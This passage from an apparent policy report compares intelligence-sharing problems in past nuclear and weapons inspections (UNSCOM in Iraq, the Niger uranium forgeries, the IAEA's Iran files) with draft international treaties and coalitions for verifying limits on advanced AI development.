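American officials had considered that the operation could discredit international arms control if discovered, but they thought discovery unlikely and the intelligence worth the risk. They also wanted their own access in case UNSCOM stopped operating. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, about the operation, but the US government did not tell Ekeus or his Australian successor, Richard Butler.

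Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Butler reportedly said in private that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". In 1997 Britain intercepted a message from an Iranian agent who had noticed unexplained transmissions in Baghdad. Its signals intelligence agency asked the NSA about them and received no explanation, even though both agencies belonged to Five Eyes.

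### What the exposure did to UNSCOM

Newspapers revealed the first operation in January 1999 and the second in March. The inspectors had already left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to resume inspections, because they gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that foreign powers used UNSCOM for spying.

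The Arms Control Association wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan feared the accusations would harm future arms control. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

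Other disputes between Iraq and the Security Council, especially over sanctions, would have delayed the inspectors' return anyway. But the United States had kept the benefits of the hidden antennas to itself, and UNSCOM's loss of credibility hurt every government that relied on its findings.

### The uranium documents from Niger

In 2003, inspectors in Iraq used their independence to contradict a claim they had received from the United States and other governments. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the CIA's first report on the subject to October 2001. The report, based on information from a foreign government, alleged that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. American officials told Fox News (2015) that the CIA did not receive the underlying documents until February 2003, shortly after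 President George W. Bush repeated the allegation of an African connection in his State of the Union address.

The US government briefed the IAEA on 4 and 5 February and said it could not confirm the reports, according to a court exhibit released by the Justice Department. It also handed over the documents that month. IAEA staff then questioned the governments of Iraq and Niger, which both denied any deal. Iraq said that an official's visit to Niger and other African countries in February 1999 might have started the rumour. The staff also compared the format, contents and signatures of the suspect documents with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government.

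In a speech to the Security Council on 7 March, published by the IAEA as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that the documents were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed. Four days later, the CIA told American officials in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute this finding. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called the documents forged, but cautioned that this did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

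The inspectors also investigated aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials suspected they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iraq said they were for rockets. The inspectors used design papers, purchase records and minutes of meetings to trace the tubes' specifications to a rocket project that began before 1987. They concluded that Iraq was unlikely to have wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

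After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry, reported in 2005 that the post-war search had also found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, less than two weeks after ElBaradei's speech. The IAEA's finding gave other governments good reason to doubt an important allegation but no means of preventing the war. Inspectors took about a month to expose the forgery, whereas the allegation had circulated inside the US government for more than a year.

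### A worked example: why a second source must be independent

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an independent check can add. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is breaking an agreement. A rival state accuses 90% of countries that break it. It also accuses 30% of innocent countries, because its spies make mistakes or an accusation serves its interests.

Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would be guilty and 900 innocent. The rival would accuse 90 of the guilty and 270 of the innocent. Of its 360 accusations, 90 would be correct, so an accusation would raise the chance of a breach from 10% to 25%.

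Inspectors now check each accusation with their own evidence. They find a breach in 80% of guilty countries and wrongly find one in 5% of innocent countries. On average, they would confirm 72 of the 90 correct accusations and 13.5 of the 270 false ones. About 84% of confirmed accusations (72 of 85.5) would therefore be correct.

The same calculation takes one line with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if innocent)

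The odds start at 1 to 9. The accusation multiplies them by 90 ÷ 30 = 3, which gives 1 to 3. The inspectors' finding multiplies them by 80 ÷ 5 = 16, which gives 16 to 3. This assumes that the inspectors' errors are unrelated to the rival's. The table shows the results with and without that assumption.

| Evidence | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| No accusation yet | 10% |
| The rival accuses the country | 25% |
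| A body with no evidence of its own repeats the accusation | 25% |
| Independent inspectors find a breach | 84% |
| Independent inspectors find nothing | 7% |
| Inspectors find a breach, but the rival's forgeries raise their error rate for innocent countries to 30% | 47% |

The body adds no evidence by repeating the rival's accusation, because it would say the same thing whether or not the rival was right. But a listener who mistook the repetition for a second independent accusation would multiply the odds by 3 again and conclude that the chance was 50%. This is a danger in practice, because the IAEA said that "a number of States" had given it the documents about Niger, and a listener could count those states as separate sources even though they had supplied copies of the same forgery.

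### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents about Iran, which it called the "alleged studies" and attributed to an unnamed member state. The collection ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, engineering drawings and videos. It described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and changes to a missile to let it carry a new payload. Together these suggested that Iran had worked on a nuclear warhead.

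A report by the IAEA (2011) explains how staff tested the material. They questioned the supplier about its forensic work and its original sources. They compared the documents with information, such as financial and travel records, from more than ten member states. They also used satellite images, published papers, inspection results and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network that had helped Iran. They judged the information "overall, credible" and thought it indicated that Iran had run a structured weapons-related programme until late 2003 and that some of the work might have continued.

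Iran had answered in 2008 with a 117-page assessment. In it, Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged, mainly because of problems with their form and format. Similar problems had exposed the Niger forgeries, so Iran's argument was worth answering. However, Iran itself also provided evidence by acknowledging that it had developed fast detonators of a type described in the documents, although it said they were for civilian and conventional military use.

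Other governments could not fully judge the dispute because the IAEA did not name the states that had supplied most of the information. More than ten states had contributed, but a reader could not tell whether they had separate sources or had partly copied one another. Iran could have helped by providing genuine records for comparison, as Niger had done, but the agency found many of Iran's answers imprecise or incomplete.

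Iran continued to dispute the origin of the evidence. In 2012 it complained to the IAEA about "forged, fabricated and false" information from Western intelligence. Iran Daily's *Iran says IAEA report based on 'fabricated' docs provided by Israel* (2025) describes a similar objection to the agency's June 2025 report. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites the same month.

### Leaks and the end of most inspections

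Iran also complained in 2012 that an American research group seemed to receive confidential IAEA reports before some member states had read them. Its foreign ministry made a similar complaint in November 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Confidential IAEA reports do leak. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quoted one on the day the agency sent it to member states. Any of those governments could have leaked it, so the leak is not evidence against the IAEA's staff.

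Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports a graver charge from earlier that month. Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies. Leaks of reports to the press do not prove this. But a country that expects air strikes has reason to worry about anyone, honest or not, who records the layout of its nuclear sites.

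The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks of June 2025 began, and it withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In an informal diplomatic paper, Iran (2026) stressed that the suspension was the agency's decision. But Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since the attacks. By November 2026 they had inspected only the Bushehr power station. They had not been able to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which they should normally verify every month, and they did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

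Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work. Better confidentiality might remove one of Iran's reasons for refusing access, but not the threat of attack.

### Checking a strong state or lending it authority

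In the Niger case, the IAEA reduced the advantage of states with large intelligence services. A government with no agents in Africa could cite a careful public finding against an American allegation. ElBaradei could announce that finding because his own staff had examined the documents and did not need American permission to publish it.

In the Iranian case, the IAEA's judgement helped the states that had supplied the evidence, because governments that distrusted American or Israeli intelligence might still believe the agency. This is useful when the evidence is sound, since a true accusation should not fail just because an unpopular state made it, but an international agency's endorsement also makes false evidence more persuasive. With UNSCOM, the United States benefited from the inspectors' access to Iraq, which made the hidden antennas possible, rather than from their conclusions.

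Tips also influence which countries inspectors investigate. Suppose two countries have secret weapons laboratories, and a well-informed state is hostile to one and allied with the other. That state will probably report its enemy and say nothing about its ally. Inspectors could check every tip honestly and still find only the enemy's laboratory. To correct this bias, inspectors need their own ways to find suspicious sites.

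### Safeguards and how well they worked

Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, set out safeguards for future inspections in Iraq. Duelfer was one of the panel's 20 members, and 14 of the 20 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they knew the problems well. They made several recommendations:

- Intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, although the two could talk in order to clarify it.
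- The UN should employ more of its own inspectors and use fewer whom governments lent for free.
- It should buy monitoring equipment independently and have suitably qualified people maintain it.
- It should have clear rules for storing sensitive information and deciding who may see it.
- The UN and the IAEA should be able to draw their own conclusions from satellite and aerial images.

The rules on staff and equipment addressed the weaknesses that had let American technicians hide antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations, but they were hard to follow completely. When inspections resumed in 2002, the IAEA hired staff from lists provided by governments and organisations such as the Arab League. It also needed a state that had helped develop and install its air samplers to help refurbish them.

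The one-way rule made spying through the inspectorate harder to justify, but agencies also got less in return for their secrets. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information that inspectors could act on. It received more towards the end of the inspections in 2003, but the amount was still limited. The rule may have been partly responsible. Governments may also have had little to offer because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, as the post-war search showed. The panel expected governments to share more with a body that had proved it could keep secrets.

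Of the IAEA's safeguards, in-house analysis worked best. The agency's staff exposed the Niger documents as forgeries, and a team of centrifuge specialists it assembled helped resolve the question of the aluminium tubes. They could also draw on what the agency had learned about Iraqi industry since 1991. Collecting information from several states was less reliable because outsiders could not check whether the sources were independent. Confidentiality rules failed to stop leaks, probably in part because dozens of governments receive the reports and the IAEA cannot discipline their officials.

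### What researchers on AI agreements take from this record

Several researchers expect national intelligence agencies to help check compliance with agreements on AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a security processor on each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used or limit its use. Intelligence agencies would look for tampering and secret chip production, and would probably report violations to an international body, as they do for nuclear weapons.

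To guard against infiltration, Aarne and Petrie want factory staff checked for links to intelligence services and representatives of each major bloc to watch production. Testers would examine a random sample of the finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. Rival blocs could also design the processor together, or each could supply its own processor for the same chip, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed.

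UNSCOM's experience supports this emphasis on joint design. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly took apart the relay stations without finding the antennas, so letting a suspicious country examine finished equipment may not be enough.

Intelligence agencies may be less useful for monitoring AI than they have been for monitoring nuclear weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that intelligence work, like satellite imagery, can show roughly what a state is building but not what its chips are computing. They therefore favour methods that need the inspected state's cooperation. One option is to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and to analyse sensitive records in a separate data centre that both sides have checked, without revealing the records to either side. Inspectors would then be unable to leak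 a model's weights or a company's training methods, because they would never see them.

Baker also considers such privacy-preserving methods essential. He recommends starting with a limited inspection system and strengthening it later, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. He expects that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI chips will be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. He wrote this in 2023, before the attacks on Iran. Technical privacy would do little to reassure a government that feared an attack on its data centres.

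The Niger case also suggests that an AI body should collect authenticated records before a dispute arises. IAEA staff could expose the forgery because they had genuine letters for comparison. Suppose the United States gave an AI body a leaked training log that supposedly showed a secret Chinese training run. If the body already held authenticated chip registers, electricity records and sample logs from both countries, it could start checking the log at once. Otherwise, it would have to ask China for comparison material in the middle of a crisis, or rely on the United States' word.

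## Two drafts of a treaty body to halt superintelligence

Inspectors looking for secret AI projects would probably need leads from national intelligence services, as nuclear inspectors do. Two draft treaties specify how those leads would reach an international body and who would decide how to respond. Both come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In September 2025, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a second version. Much of the wording is the same, but the September draft gives the final decision to a council of 15 states and the November draft gives it to the United States and China.

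### What the treaty would ban

Both drafts would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The authors believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. They want to halt its development until researchers have solved this problem, which could take decades.

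In practice, the ban would apply to the computing that leads up to superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A gigawatt of the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 could perform about 6,000 times the treaty's limit in 90 days. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to be reported and could be monitored. Anyone who owned the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared site. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

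Because the limit is so low, inspectors would have to find data centres far smaller than Horinger. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned amount of training, assuming the chips run at half their top speed. They also used their own judgement to rate how much various methods would help foreign governments find each cluster.

| Chips in the cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Help from satellites and aircraft | Help from whistleblowers |
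|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | High | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | High | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Some | High |
| 100 | 117 days | None | High |
| 16 | 2 years | None | High |

They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to detect. Finding smaller sites would therefore require sales records, inspections and people willing to disclose them.

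### September's agency and November's coalition

The September draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled mainly on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Every party to the treaty would have one vote in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget. The conference would elect ten members of an executive council for two-year terms, with seats spread fairly among regions. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Under the rules in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, these five would have no veto. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

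The agency would have an Information Consolidation division to pool and analyse intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. The division could prompt the council to consider an inspection. The agency would also collect information itself, by having its own staff monitor declared data centres.

The November draft keeps the division but places it in a smaller technical body that coordinates the work of governments. An executive council sits above this body and initially has only two members, the United States and China. The council can act only by consensus, so either country can block it, and each can also veto the technical body's decisions. Both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services. The technical body must give them everything it receives or produces, including inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either.

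The version that Scher and colleagues published in July, in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, still names the United States and China as the council's initial members and allows for others later. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two. States with great power or with leverage over AI development might join, and the Netherlands or South Korea could fit that description. But under a consensus rule each new member would add a veto, so the founders would have a reason to keep the council small.

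All parties would fund the September agency, on a scale based on the one for the UN budget, while only council members would fund the November coalition. Under the November draft, Kenya would save its contribution but lose its vote on the budget.

### One tip about a hidden data centre

The table uses a hypothetical case in which a technician in China helps install 2,000 H100s inside a working aluminium smelter, then flees to Kenya with photographs. Smelters use so much electricity that the chips' roughly 3 megawatts would not stand out. Kenya sends the photographs to the Information Consolidation division and requests a challenge inspection. In this case, both countries are parties to the treaty and Kenya has no seat on the council.

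| Question | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the tip? | Kenya and the division, then the 15 council members | Kenya and the division, which must pass the tip to Washington and Beijing |
| Who checks it? | The division's analysts, with any intelligence that states volunteer | The division, and American and Chinese intelligence separately |
| Who can block an inspection? | A large enough group of council members, but no single state | The United States or China |
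| How soon must China open the site? | Within 24 hours of the council's decision | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Who inspects? | Agency officials whom China and Kenya both approve | Inspectors whom China and Kenya both approve |
| Who sees the result? | The council, which reports compliance matters to all parties | Washington and Beijing, which decide what to tell the others |
| Who rules on a violation? | The council, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

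China would find out about the tip in both cases, since it has a permanent seat on the September council. But under the September draft, the division could first compare the photographs with chip registers and other states' intelligence without telling Beijing. Under the November draft, it would have to hand them over without making those comparisons first, and China could start moving the chips while the council was still discussing the request.

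If all 15 members of the council in the September draft voted, eight votes would be enough to approve the inspection, so it could pass even if China and the United States both voted against it. Under the November draft, China could refuse the inspection, and Kenya would have no vote.

This difference matters less than it seems, because no council could physically force China to open the smelter. China could ignore the September council's decision, but only by openly breaking the treaty. Under the November draft, it could use its veto without breaking any rule, but this would still alarm the United States, which might leave the treaty or act alone. China would therefore have some reason to allow an inspection even without a majority vote against it.

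Under either draft, inspectors might arrive too late, because the 2,000 chips could reach the banned amount of training in about six days and neither draft sets a deadline for the council to decide on an inspection. If Kenya first used the ordinary procedure for raising a concern, China would have five days to explain itself, and then 24 hours to open the site once the council had approved an inspection. China could also object to individual inspectors, although both drafts try to prevent delays by having lists of approved inspectors ready. Completing one banned run would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they considered dangerous with the methods of 2025.

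Suppose the smelter is in Brazil. In September's version little changes, except that Brazil might not have a seat on the council. In November's version the United States and China could order the inspection on their own, and Brazil would have to let inspectors in without getting a vote. But if the smelter were in a country the United States wanted to protect, the United States could use its veto to keep inspectors out.

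Under the drafts, if inspections failed, any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. Every party would have this right, but the United States could use it against China far more easily than Kenya could. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against actions that met the treaty's conditions. The council would review each action, but in the November draft the country that had carried out a strike could veto a finding that it was unjustified.

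### Why the authors rely on national intelligence

Neither draft creates an international spy service. The notes to both say it would be "unprecedented" for a treaty to require a self-sufficient intelligence agency good enough to reassure states. They also say such an agency is unnecessary because superintelligence would threaten every country, giving each a strong reason to watch for it.

The test-ban organisation can detect explosions from abroad, but an AI agency trying to find a hidden project on its own would need informants in its members' laboratories and perhaps access to their communications. Few governments would agree to that. The argument that every state has a reason to watch is weaker, because some states lack the means. Kenya would be in as much danger as the United States but has nothing like its satellites or intelligence services.

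The November draft goes further because Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips and would accept only verification based on their own analysis. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's limits on nuclear arms themselves, without creating a large international inspectorate.

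The September draft had already raised this possibility. Its notes concede that a central agency needs more trust between countries, and that governments might doubt its independence from its strongest members. They suggest that the United States and China could instead start with a narrow agreement and bring in other countries later. The draft kept the larger agency to show what would be possible if leaders around the world recognised the danger, and in the hope that countries would gradually build trust by running it together.

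UNSCOM's experience in Iraq, where American intelligence secretly exploited the inspections, supports their doubts about a central agency. The rule against filtering would prevent a similar problem, because neither the United States nor China would have to worry that the technical body's staff were showing the other more.

But the same rule would discourage both powers from sharing secrets. If the CIA gave the technical body a report from an agent inside a Chinese laboratory, the body would have to pass it to Beijing. The CIA would presumably withhold the report, and China would do the same with reports from its own sources. The Information Consolidation division would receive plenty of chip registers and inspection reports but little secret intelligence about the two countries that matter most. The September agency could at least keep an American report confidential while its analysts looked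 for other evidence, as the IAEA did with documents about Iran.

### What smaller parties would have to accept

Under the November draft, most countries would give up much information and receive little in return. A party would have to register its large chip clusters and update the register every 90 days. It would need the technical body's approval to move AI chips, even within its own borders. A Brazilian university planning a training run of 10²³ operations would have to submit its code and give staff supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors could not take data away from the site, but the technical body would share information about the run with both powers.

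The September rules were less strict. The Brazilian university would report the run to the agency and could start after 30 days if the agency did not respond. The agency would keep the information to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would have to give every party enough information to judge the violation for itself. This is close to how the test-ban organisation works. Smaller states lost the right to this information in the November draft.

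Parties other than the United States and China would keep some influence. Any party could request an inspection, and the council could invite parties to its discussions and show them sensitive material. Each party would also have a representative in the division that defines restricted research. But the council could overrule that division and would choose which parties to invite. The technical body could give other parties a summary of its model tests, while the United States and China would be entitled to the full results.

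A government that has to rely on the two powers' findings would have more reason to trust some than others. If China reported that it had found no hidden data centres in the United States, other countries could take this fairly seriously, because China would gain by exposing one. They would have less reason to believe a joint accusation against India, because both powers might want to keep a third country from catching up, so their agreement would not amount to two independent checks.

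Under the September draft, an amendment would need every party's acceptance, although one that the council recommended would pass if nobody objected within 90 days. The November draft would let the council change the rules without anyone else's consent, and amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed. A country that disliked the new rules could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would then have no right to buy more.

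MIRI recognises that smaller countries might hesitate to join, mainly because monitoring is expensive and they have less intelligence infrastructure. It suggests that richer members share the costs, provide technical help and give poorer members access to the coalition's computing power for useful applications. This would help, especially in countries that have few chips now, but it would not let a finance ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta check whether the United States and China were complying with the treaty.

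The coalition could easily fix part of this. It could restore the September rule on violations and let all parties see how many declared chips each country has, without revealing their exact locations. Smaller states could bargain for such rights together, and some researchers have proposed that middle powers form their own agreement. The United States and China would find it harder to give the others a vote on inspections, since either might then face inspections it could not block.

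### Whistleblowers as a source no state controls

Whistleblowers could give a shared body information that no government had chosen to release. A secret project would need engineers, suppliers and construction workers, and some of them might fear superintelligence themselves. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out protections that the November draft largely repeats:

- Governments may not punish people who report violations in good faith. The ban covers dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and threats, and it extends to relatives and close associates.
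- Confidentiality agreements cannot prevent someone from reporting a violation.
- People can report anonymously to the international body or use a channel in their own country.
- Parties must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, and help them travel safely.
- Revealing a protected person's identity without authorisation is itself a violation of the treaty.

According to the notes, nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants against their own governments, but asylum for people with secret knowledge has precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

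The promises would be weakest in a country that was secretly breaking the treaty, where a whistleblower's information would be most valuable. Its government would be unlikely to respect the rights of the person who exposed it, and asylum helps only those who get out. Paying whistleblowers might persuade more people to take the risk. Scher and colleagues mention this option but warn that it could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

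The November draft creates a further risk for whistleblowers. It requires the technical body to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but also to withhold nothing from the United States or China, and it does not say which rule takes priority. A Chinese engineer who gave her name to the technical body could not be sure that it would be kept from the Chinese government, and an American engineer would have the same worry about the US government. An explicit exception for names and identifying details would help. Until there was one, a whistleblower would be safer reporting anonymously or through a third country, as the technician in Kenya did.

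An independent source can also be wrong. A rival's intelligence service could send a false whistleblower with forged photographs, like the forged letters about uranium from Niger. The agency in the September draft would have its own inspectors to check such a story. Under the November draft, a smaller state would depend on the United States and China both wanting the truth.

### Objections and the authors' replies

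Critics have asked what would stop a country outside the treaty from building superintelligence while the members held back. MIRI replies that such a country would struggle to get the chips, because a handful of companies control the supply. If the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, outsiders could not easily replace chips that wore out. MIRI admits that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

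Better algorithms could also weaken the treaty's own limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to offer the same protection. They therefore want to restrict research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, a majority of the council could keep the tighter limits in place under the September version, while either the United States or China could block them under the November version.

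Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared by several countries as safeguards. The September draft fits this reply better than their own draft does, because theirs lets two governments control the council and decide how much everyone else may know.

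The authors agree with critics that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, so they describe a series of smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. Next, the two countries would confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. They would also announce large training runs in advance. Other countries could make voluntary disclosures at this stage and join formal commitments later.

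These steps could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing, and would be much easier to agree on than a ban. They would also widen the gap in knowledge between the two powers and everyone else, at least at first. Each power would learn about the other's training runs, while their allies would still depend on what the two chose to tell them.

### Belfield's slower route from reports to inspections

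*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a body that would develop more gradually and would not halt frontier AI. Governments would first require their own companies to report large training runs and data centres. An International AI Agency would then help make these national rules consistent and check that countries were applying them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.

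The agency would grow out of the network of AI security institutes. The network's members would begin by testing frontier models and strengthening the network, then agree on safeguards at international summits and monitor whether countries followed them. They would try out audits and inspections of data centres only after that. The institutes have already begun the testing and the work on the network.

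Belfield would attract members through a separate agreement under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing, so companies would have less to fear from foreign inspectors than under either MIRI draft.

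Such an agency could begin without China, since it would start from cooperation among allies. It would then have no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and members would still need American intelligence or their own to learn what China was doing. The chip agreement would build on existing export controls, so the United States would probably have a large say in which countries qualified.

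## Coalitions of middle powers, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Belfield's agency would grow out of America's alliances, and the agreements MIRI drafted would require both the United States and China. Other researchers have designed agreements that countries without leading AI developers could start themselves. Governments have been more cautious. In 2026 Britain offered to share its testing expertise with other middle powers and proposed a global compact on AI safety. That year China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which many developing countries joined.

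### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

Alex Amadori and coauthors propose a binding agreement for middle powers that want to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. They want to give these countries an alternative to the "Vassal's Wager", a strategy in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning the race.

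The agreement would work alongside an inspection system, and the authors suggest borrowing the monitoring rules from MIRI's US–China-led draft. Members would then monitor large training runs, AI chips and restricted research on their own territory. The agreement adds pressure on countries that refuse to accept the same rules:

1. Members control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
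2. If an outsider's research crosses agreed red lines, members tighten these controls and add targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

The coalition would learn little about the United States and China from the borrowed rules while those two countries stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and American companies train frontier models openly. The coalition would instead need to know how close those companies were to a red line, such as automating AI research, and the best evidence of that would be inside them.

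Members would also have to agree on that evidence before imposing penalties together. The plan's own summary contains no procedure for pooling findings or settling disputes about them. Originator control could also stop members from showing one another American intelligence about an American company. MIRI's September draft has a rule that gives every party enough information to judge a violation for itself. That rule would suit this coalition well, but members would need evidence they were free to share.

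The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The population requirement is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. To reach 20%, they would need to add either India or roughly the combined populations of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A coalition of this size could not consist only of America's close allies, so members would have to share sensitive findings with governments they trust less.

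### Pressure on one member at a time

A critic of the agreement objected that Washington could pressure members separately and make it attractive for one to leave early. The agreement already included terms meant to limit this danger. No country would have to impose penalties until the coalition was large, and all members would then act at once, so that retaliation would fall on the whole group.

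But the United States could still choose whom to punish. Amadori called the objection "a good point" and acknowledged that the first version of the plan did not address it. One possible remedy was to impose very heavy penalties on members that left. Amadori thought the coalition would depend on leaders who were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival or independence. Members with weaker motives might be easy to split from the coalition.

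Penalties for leaving could deter countries from joining. Compensating members for American tariffs might work better. If tariffs cost one member $10 billion a year, a coalition with a fifth of world output could replace the whole loss for about 0.04% of its members' combined income. But money could not replace American missile warnings or access to a restricted model, the losses a close ally would fear most.

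The paper predicts that diplomatic and economic pressure would work best early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept even complete isolation for a few years in return for permanent dominance. But governments are least likely to accept the burdens of such an agreement early, when the danger still seems distant.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

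The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would put most of the world's frontier computing power under a common organisation. It builds on *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under that idea, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, much as a state that launches nuclear weapons expects retaliation.

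That form of deterrence favours states that can spy on and sabotage a superpower. The newer strategy would give some of the same power to every member of an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would gather chips in a few guarded sites, develop AI there and let members use its models for approved purposes. It would monitor the models' interactions with the outside world and share knowledge of the technologies they produced. A quota system could eventually allocate computing power partly by population, which would favour countries such as Indonesia over the current leaders.

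The organisation could punish a violation by restricting a state's access to advanced models, and in the most serious cases to computing power in general. Members could also enforce the rules themselves. A large minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off chips remotely, and a state with suitable weapons could attack a computing site on its own as a last resort. The organisation would therefore put the sites far from cities.

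The organisation's early structure is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in May 1950 and whose institutions were working by August 1952. But all six of the Community's founding members had coal or steel to pool, whereas the United States holds most of the world's AI computing power and would have to place it under an organisation it did not control. The strategy suggests that France, Britain and the European Union could start with a smaller group and a shared research centre. That group would control few of the world's AI chips until the United States joined.

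### Why each member would have its own switch

The main argument for giving members monitoring and shutdown powers is that if one country gained control of the organisation's managers, the others could still see what the organisation's computers were doing and stop them. A low voting threshold for shutdown also makes it harder for a majority that favours a dangerous project to protect it.

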